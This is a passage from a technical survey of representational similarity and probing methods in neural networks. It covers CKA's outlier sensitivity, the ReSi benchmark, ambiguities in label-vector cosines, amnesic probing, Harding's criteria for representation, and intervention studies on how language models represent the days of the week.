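where ρ is the share of inputs in S and D is the effective number of dimensions, (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ². This limit equals the CKA between X and a single unit that records only which group an input belongs to, because the gap between the groups eventually swamps every other distance.

For the photographs and the layer X = [x₁, x₂], let S be the two birds and move the fish further away. Then ρ is 1/2, the mean of the birds has squared length 1/4, the average squared length is 1/2 and D is 2, so CKA falls from 1 towards 0.71. It falls much further if only one input moves. With 10,000 inputs, 100 effective dimensions and an outlier that had average length before it moved, the limit is about 0.001. Yet the shift has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are at right angles to the direction of the shift.

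Davari and colleagues tested CKA on an image classifier with nine layers. They fitted linear boundaries between the ten categories in the last layer before the output, then moved the representations of all images in one category in a direction that crossed none of the boundaries. CKA between the original and altered representations quickly fell to about 0, while the same boundaries still classified over 90% of the images correctly. Moving the representation of one image among 10,000 had a similar effect, though it had to move much further.

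They also trained the network to produce chosen patterns of CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs close to the original ones. Raising the CKA between the first and last layers as far as possible lowered accuracy from 85.9% to 85.4%. They also made the table of layer-by-layer scores resemble a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, with accuracies between 85.3% and 85.7%. When they trained the network to raise CKA between all the layers, without specifying how, it learned to push some images of one category far away from the rest, which is the edit in the theorem.

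Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA, since some of the edits may not occur in many applications. But they also cite a finding by Thao Nguyen and colleagues that the high CKA between the later layers of very wide or deep networks came from a few outlier images that dominated the score. So a high CKA between layers doesn't by itself show that the later ones do nothing. Kornblith and colleagues' conclusion about their over-deep network is safer because they checked it with probes.

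### The ReSi benchmark

Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, compared 23 measures using eleven network designs and six datasets of texts, images and graphs (sets of linked items). Their benchmark has six tests:

1. **Accuracy.** Ten models differ only in their random seed. Do less similar pairs differ more in accuracy?
2. **Outputs.** With the same models, do less similar pairs disagree more on individual inputs?
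3. **Random labels.** Groups of models train on data with different shares of random labels. Are models more similar within a group than between groups?
4. **Shortcuts.** Groups train on data where a planted clue gives away the label always, sometimes or only by chance. Are models more similar within a group?
5. **Augmentation.** Groups train on data with different amounts of artificial variation, such as altered copies of images. Are models more similar within a group?
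6. **Layers.** Within one model, are neighbouring layers more similar than distant ones?

The first two tests compare similarity with behaviour. The other four compare it with differences that the experimenters built in. These are the results for one language model (BERT, on sentence pairs) and one image model (ResNet-18):

| Test | CKA, text | CKA, images | SVCCA, text | SVCCA, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
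| Accuracy | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Outputs | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Random labels | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| Shortcuts | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| Augmentation | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Layers | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.20 |

The figures for accuracy, outputs and layers are rank correlations. For the other three tests, 1 means every pair from the same group scored higher than every mixed pair. Guessing would give a result equal to the proportion of pairs that come from the same group, which is 0.44 for two groups of five models and lower with more groups.

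When experimenters changed the image model's training data, CKA always separated models that relied on the planted clue from models that did not. It is much less useful for predicting how models that differ only in random seed will behave. Ten models give just 45 pairs, and many pairs share a model, so a correlation of 0.3 is barely distinguishable from zero. The benchmark also tests each measure at only one setting, which matters for SVCCA because its score depends heavily on the cutoff.

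Klabunde and colleagues found that no measure performed best across texts, images and graphs. CKA ranked near the top for images, while SVCCA did not stand out anywhere. The orthogonal Procrustes distance was usually in the top third.

### Different geometry, same ability

A low CKA between two networks doesn't imply that they differ in ability. Shkolnikov (2026) trained linear probes on the frozen features of various vision models to predict the bend of five fingers from photographs of hands. Across the 28 pairs formed by eight of these models, the rank correlation between a pair's CKA and the difference in their probe accuracy was 0.03 (p = 0.88). SigLIP 2 and CLIP had the lowest CKA, 0.41, but their probes explained almost the same share of the variance (0.559 and 0.551). DINOv2 and DINOv3 had the highest, 0.88, but their probes differed more (0.523 and 0.556).

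However, five of the models were within 0.012 of one another in accuracy, so there was little difference for CKA to predict. Shkolnikov also points out that the task requires only five output numbers while the features have 1,024 dimensions, so very different representations can support equally good readouts. If CKA reflects agreement between readouts averaged over many tasks, as in the result that Chan and colleagues cite, it need not predict success on one of them. Two probes with equal accuracy may also make different mistakes, which this comparison of accuracy would miss.

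Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026), in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, identify a reason why equally good representations can score as different. Suppose the inputs are directions on a circle and a layer has four units whose preferred directions are 90° apart. Each unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's preferred direction, or 0 if the cosine is negative. Rotating all four preferred directions by the same angle φ does not change how well the layer encodes direction. For any φ, the difference between the activations of two opposite units is the input's coordinate along their shared axis, so a linear readout can recover the input exactly.

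The Gram matrix changes with φ. For the inputs north, east, south and west, neighbouring inputs have an inner product of sin φ · cos φ. This is 0 at φ = 0, where all four inputs are at right angles, and 0.5 at φ = 45°. The linear CKA between the layers at these two angles is 2/√6, or about 0.82, although neither layer contains anything that the other lacks.

Turning the preferred directions is not a rotation of activation space, because the units cut off negative values. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that the Gram matrix stays the same for all inputs only if a single rotation or reflection of activation space relates the two layers. They also prove that the two layers work equally well for a task in which all directions are equivalent. If north has a special role in the task, the turn can matter, and the change in CKA may be informative. They call the effect a confound in the statistical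 sense, meaning that researchers have to take it into account.

### What a model's outputs determine

The opposite inference, from similar outputs to similar representations, also fails in general. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, a paper from the NeurIPS conference of 2025, study models that choose among labels or next tokens by the rule

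p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

Here f(x) is the final layer's vector for the input, and g(y) is the vector for the label y. Earlier researchers had proved that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities, and their vectors span the whole space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final-layer vectors into the other's, so the mean CCA between the two layers is 1.

This guarantee fails if the probabilities are only nearly the same. Nielsen and colleagues construct two models that pick the same label for every input but arrange the labels differently, so that a label close to the chosen one in the first model is far from it in the second. Lengthening the label vectors makes each model more confident in its top choice and shrinks the probabilities of the other labels towards zero. Kullback–Leibler divergence gives very little weight to differences in improbable labels, so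 in their simulation the divergence between the models fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The final layers did not change, and the mean CCA between them stayed near 0.001.

They looked for the same effect in image classifiers with only two dimensions in the final layer. Trucks lay between cars and ships in one training run, and between cars and horses in another. The losses on test images were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but mean CCA between the two models was 0.55. This is good evidence that models can perform equally well with different arrangements. It is not really an example of the theorem, because the divergence between the two models' outputs, about 1.1, was not small.

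Nielsen and colleagues also prove that two models have similar representations if their outputs are close enough under a stricter distance. This distance is based on how much the differences in the models' log-probabilities vary, so improbable labels count as well. If it is at most ε, a measure of dissimilarity between the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. As the dissimilarity measure cannot usefully exceed 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2M). That threshold is 0.25 for the two-dimensional image classifiers, whose outputs were about 1.55 apart, and about 0.0001 for a language model with 4,096 dimensions. The result covers only the final layer and the label vectors, so it doesn't apply to the middle layers where researchers usually use CKA.

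A more basic problem with cosines between label vectors is that output probabilities don't determine them. In *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us* (ICML 2026), Nielsen and Grivas prove that for any two labels of such a model, there is another model that gives the same probabilities for every input but has a cosine of 1 or −1 between those labels' vectors.

Adding the same vector v to every label vector adds f(x)·v to every label's score. This leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on differences between scores, but it can change the cosine between two label vectors. Suppose the toy vectors for robin, (1, 1, 1, 0), and fish, (1, 0, 0, 1), are label vectors. Their cosine is 0.41. Subtracting their midpoint from every label vector gives (0, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) for robin and (0, −0.5, −0.5, 0.5) for fish, so the cosine becomes −1.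 Adding (−1, 1, 1, −2) to the original vectors instead gives (0, 2, 2, −2) and (0, 1, 1, −1), so the cosine becomes 1.

Centring the label vectors would remove this freedom, but one could still apply an invertible map to the label vectors and undo it in the final layer. The differences between label vectors are more informative, since Nielsen and Grivas show that the cosines between all these differences determine which rankings of the labels a model can produce. In classifiers that can give an input several labels at once, the ordinary cosines determine which combinations of labels are possible. So a cosine between label vectors can be interpreted only with the rule that turns the vectors into probabilities.

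*Global Geometry Is Not Enough for Vision Representations* tests whether the overall shape of a vision model's cloud of points predicts what the model can do. Researchers often take it as a sign of quality if the points spread evenly in all directions. Across 21 vision models, statistics of this kind had close to zero correlation with how well the models distinguish scenes with the same parts in different arrangements, such as a nut on top of a washer and a washer on top of a nut. A measure of how the output responds to small changes in the input did track this ability. The paper attributes this to the usual training objectives, which control how the points spread out but not how the output responds to small changes.

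"On top of" is a one-way relation, so this test comes closer to addressing Miyashita's objection than most tests of similarity scores do. But the statistics describe a cloud of points as a whole, regardless of which scene is at which point. Their failure is therefore little evidence about probes or cosines, which depend on where individual inputs lie.

### Information that a network contains but doesn't use

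A probe's accuracy has a similar weakness, because a layer can contain information that the network never uses. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy trained models to judge whether one sentence implies another, using data in which a grammatical property, such as verb tense, had the same value in every example. The property could not help with the task, but probes still detected it in the trained models. Much of the information seemed to come from the models' pretrained word vectors. In a version with artificial data, probes detected a property well above chance even though it was random noise, irrelevant to the task.

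Control tasks with random labels test whether a probe could have succeeded by memorising, but not whether the network depends on the information the probe found.

Amnesic probing addresses the question of use. Yanai Elazar, Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues introduced it in a 2021 paper. The idea is to remove a property from the activations and see whether the model's behaviour changes. To remove, say, a word's part of speech, they fit a linear probe with weights w and subtract from each vector its component along w:

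h − (w·h / w·w) w

*Amnesic Probing* tests whether BERT uses a property that a linear probe can detect in its vectors. It removes the direction the probe relies on from every vector, so that probe no longer works. Another linear probe may still succeed using other directions, so the method fits a new one and repeats the removal until a newly fitted probe does no better than guessing. The edited vectors then go back into the network. Removing any set of directions does some damage, so the paper also removes the same number of random directions as a control. In BERT, the accuracy of a probe for a property did not predict how much the model's word predictions suffered when that property was removed.

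The method can remove too little or too much. It removes only what a linear probe can find. Logistic regression learns nothing from the earlier example in which a label is 1 when exactly one of two coordinates is 1, so with such probes the procedure would stop at once and leave the information in place for any later layer that can use it. The deleted directions may also carry other properties, so a drop in performance might come from losing one of those instead.

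### Harding's three criteria

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, builds a philosophical account of representation around these problems. In machine learning, "representation" usually means any vector of activations, as it does for X. Philosophers of cognitive science use the word for something that helps to explain behaviour. On Harding's account, the activations at a layer represent a property in this second sense if they meet three criteria:

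- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. In practice, a probe can predict it from them.
- **Use.** The network uses this information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations for a particular input can get the property wrong.

To test for use, a researcher makes an *ablate* intervention on an input's activation h. For every successful probe g that is a plausible stand-in for the way the later layers read the property, the edited activation a(h) must leave the probe less certain:

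H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

where H is the entropy of the probe's predictions. The edit must also leave the predictions of probes for all other properties almost unchanged. If the network's output then gets worse, it was using the information. Harding requires the condition to hold for many probes because nobody knows exactly how the later layers read the activations. With a single probe, an experimenter could delete a direction that the network never reads and wrongly conclude that it doesn't use the property.

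The test for misrepresentation instead edits the activation to move the probes' predictions towards the true label. In Harding's example, a version of BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If editing the activation so that the probes classify "waltzes" as a noun makes BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical, the original activation misrepresented the word.

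This third criterion matters for one-way relations. A network can have the relation between robin and bird backwards, whereas a similarity score can only be too high or too low. Harding's test can detect a reversed relation. If reversing the order that a probe finds between two concepts improves the network's answers about them, the network had the relation backwards.

No experiment can try every probe or control for every property, so Harding treats representation as a matter of degree. Hierarchies of concepts create a further difficulty. Suppose an experimenter wants to remove the information that a robin is a bird but keep the information about its species. A probe for "is a bird" could identify the species and add up the probabilities of all the bird species. If this counts as a plausible probe, no edit can meet both conditions, because the probe can still recover "bird" from the species.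 The more closely a network's concepts depend on one another, the harder it is to remove one without affecting the others.

### Swapping one weekday for another

*Context Is King* (David and Fomin, 2026) combines a geometric measurement with an intervention. Language models tend to arrange the days of the week in a circle. David and Fomin gave models a prompt declaring a new order, such as one beginning "Wednesday, Monday", and asked questions such as which day comes one step after Monday. For each day, they averaged the activations at the last token of the prompt over many phrasings. They then used RSA to compare the distances between these seven averages with the distances between the days around the usual circle and around the newly declared one.

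In Gemma-31B, a language model, the correlation was 0.87 with the new order and −0.03 with the normal one, so the arrangement had followed the prompt. It did so much less closely in smaller models, and in one of them, Qwen-9B, it remained the normal circle.

The intervention replaced the activation at the token for the day in the question with the activation for another day. If the question was about Monday and the replacement came from Thursday, the model should name the day after Thursday. When the prompt gave a scrambled order of the days, Gemma-31B named the day after the replacement in that order every time, across 42 pairs of days and two scrambled orders. When the prompt used the normal order, it named the normal next day every time. Answers matched the other order only at chance, about one time in seven. A random vector of the same length also produced the predicted answer only at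 chance.

These results are very clean and rule out a model that looks up the next day in a fixed table, but they don't show that the model uses the circle. David and Fomin measured the circle at the last token of the prompt but made the swap at the token for the day, so they never edited the geometry they had measured. The swap changed which day the question was about. A model with no circle could pass this test by finding the replacement day in the prompt's list and reading off the next item. David and Fomin conclude that the intervention shows that the day's identity matters, and at what depth in the network, but not which geometric direction carries the effect.

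Distances around the circle also can't determine the order of the days, because they are the same clockwise and anticlockwise. A correlation of 0.87 therefore fits "the day before" as well as "the day after". The model's answers go in the right direction, so something other than those distances must determine it.

The models also could not chain the steps reliably without writing out their reasoning. On questions of one to six steps, Gemma-31B was right 57% of the time and Qwen-27B 44% when they had to answer immediately. When the prompt told them to work one step at a time, they were right 100% and 99% of the time. This fits Russin and colleagues' distinction between reading an answer off a stored arrangement and working through the links one by one, since the larger models had a stored arrangement but still needed to work through the links.

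David and Fomin also declared a hierarchy among unrelated words such as "apple", "river" and "chair". In a tree four levels deep, the distances between words correlated with their differences in level, at 0.73 for Gemma-31B and 0.63 for Qwen-27B. Words on the same level were close together, and parents and children were furthest apart, so a similarity threshold would have identified the wrong pairs as related. David and Fomin did not run an intervention in this part of the study, and they leave partial orders to future work.

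### Testing a relation by intervention

An intervention can show that a network uses a geometric pattern. If changing part of an activation changes the output in the predicted way, and a matched random change does not, the network uses that part. This doesn't establish that the part encodes a relation. Suppose that deleting one direction from the vector for "robin" makes a model stop calling robins birds. The model might relate the concepts of robin and bird, or it might store "bird" as a separate label on robin, wren and owl, with nothing connecting any of them to the concept of a bird. Amnesic probing and Harding's tests, as usually applied, are like ordinary probes in that they test for properties of one input rather than relations.

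Sakata and colleagues came closest to testing a relation by intervention. They replaced one parent with another, such as France with Germany in a sentence about Paris, but they didn't test the relation in reverse. If the edit only strengthened the model's association between Paris and Germany, the model might also have become more likely to output that Germany is part of Paris. If the edit changed the model's answer about whether Paris is part of Germany, but not its answer about whether Germany is part of Paris, that would be evidence for a one-way link.

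Testing a chain of inferences, such as robin to bird to animal, requires a different edit. An experimenter could change the vector for "bird" so that the model no longer counts birds as animals, leave "robin" alone, and ask the model whether a robin is an animal. If the answer changes, the model gets from robin to animal by way of bird. If it doesn't, the geometric view may still be right. In an order embedding, the vector for "robin" already encodes every category a robin belongs to, so editing "bird" would not affect it, yet comparing the coordinates of the unedited vectors recovers the hierarchy perfectly. The experiment would show whether a network follows the chain when it answers or has stored the conclusion in advance, which similarity scores cannot reveal.
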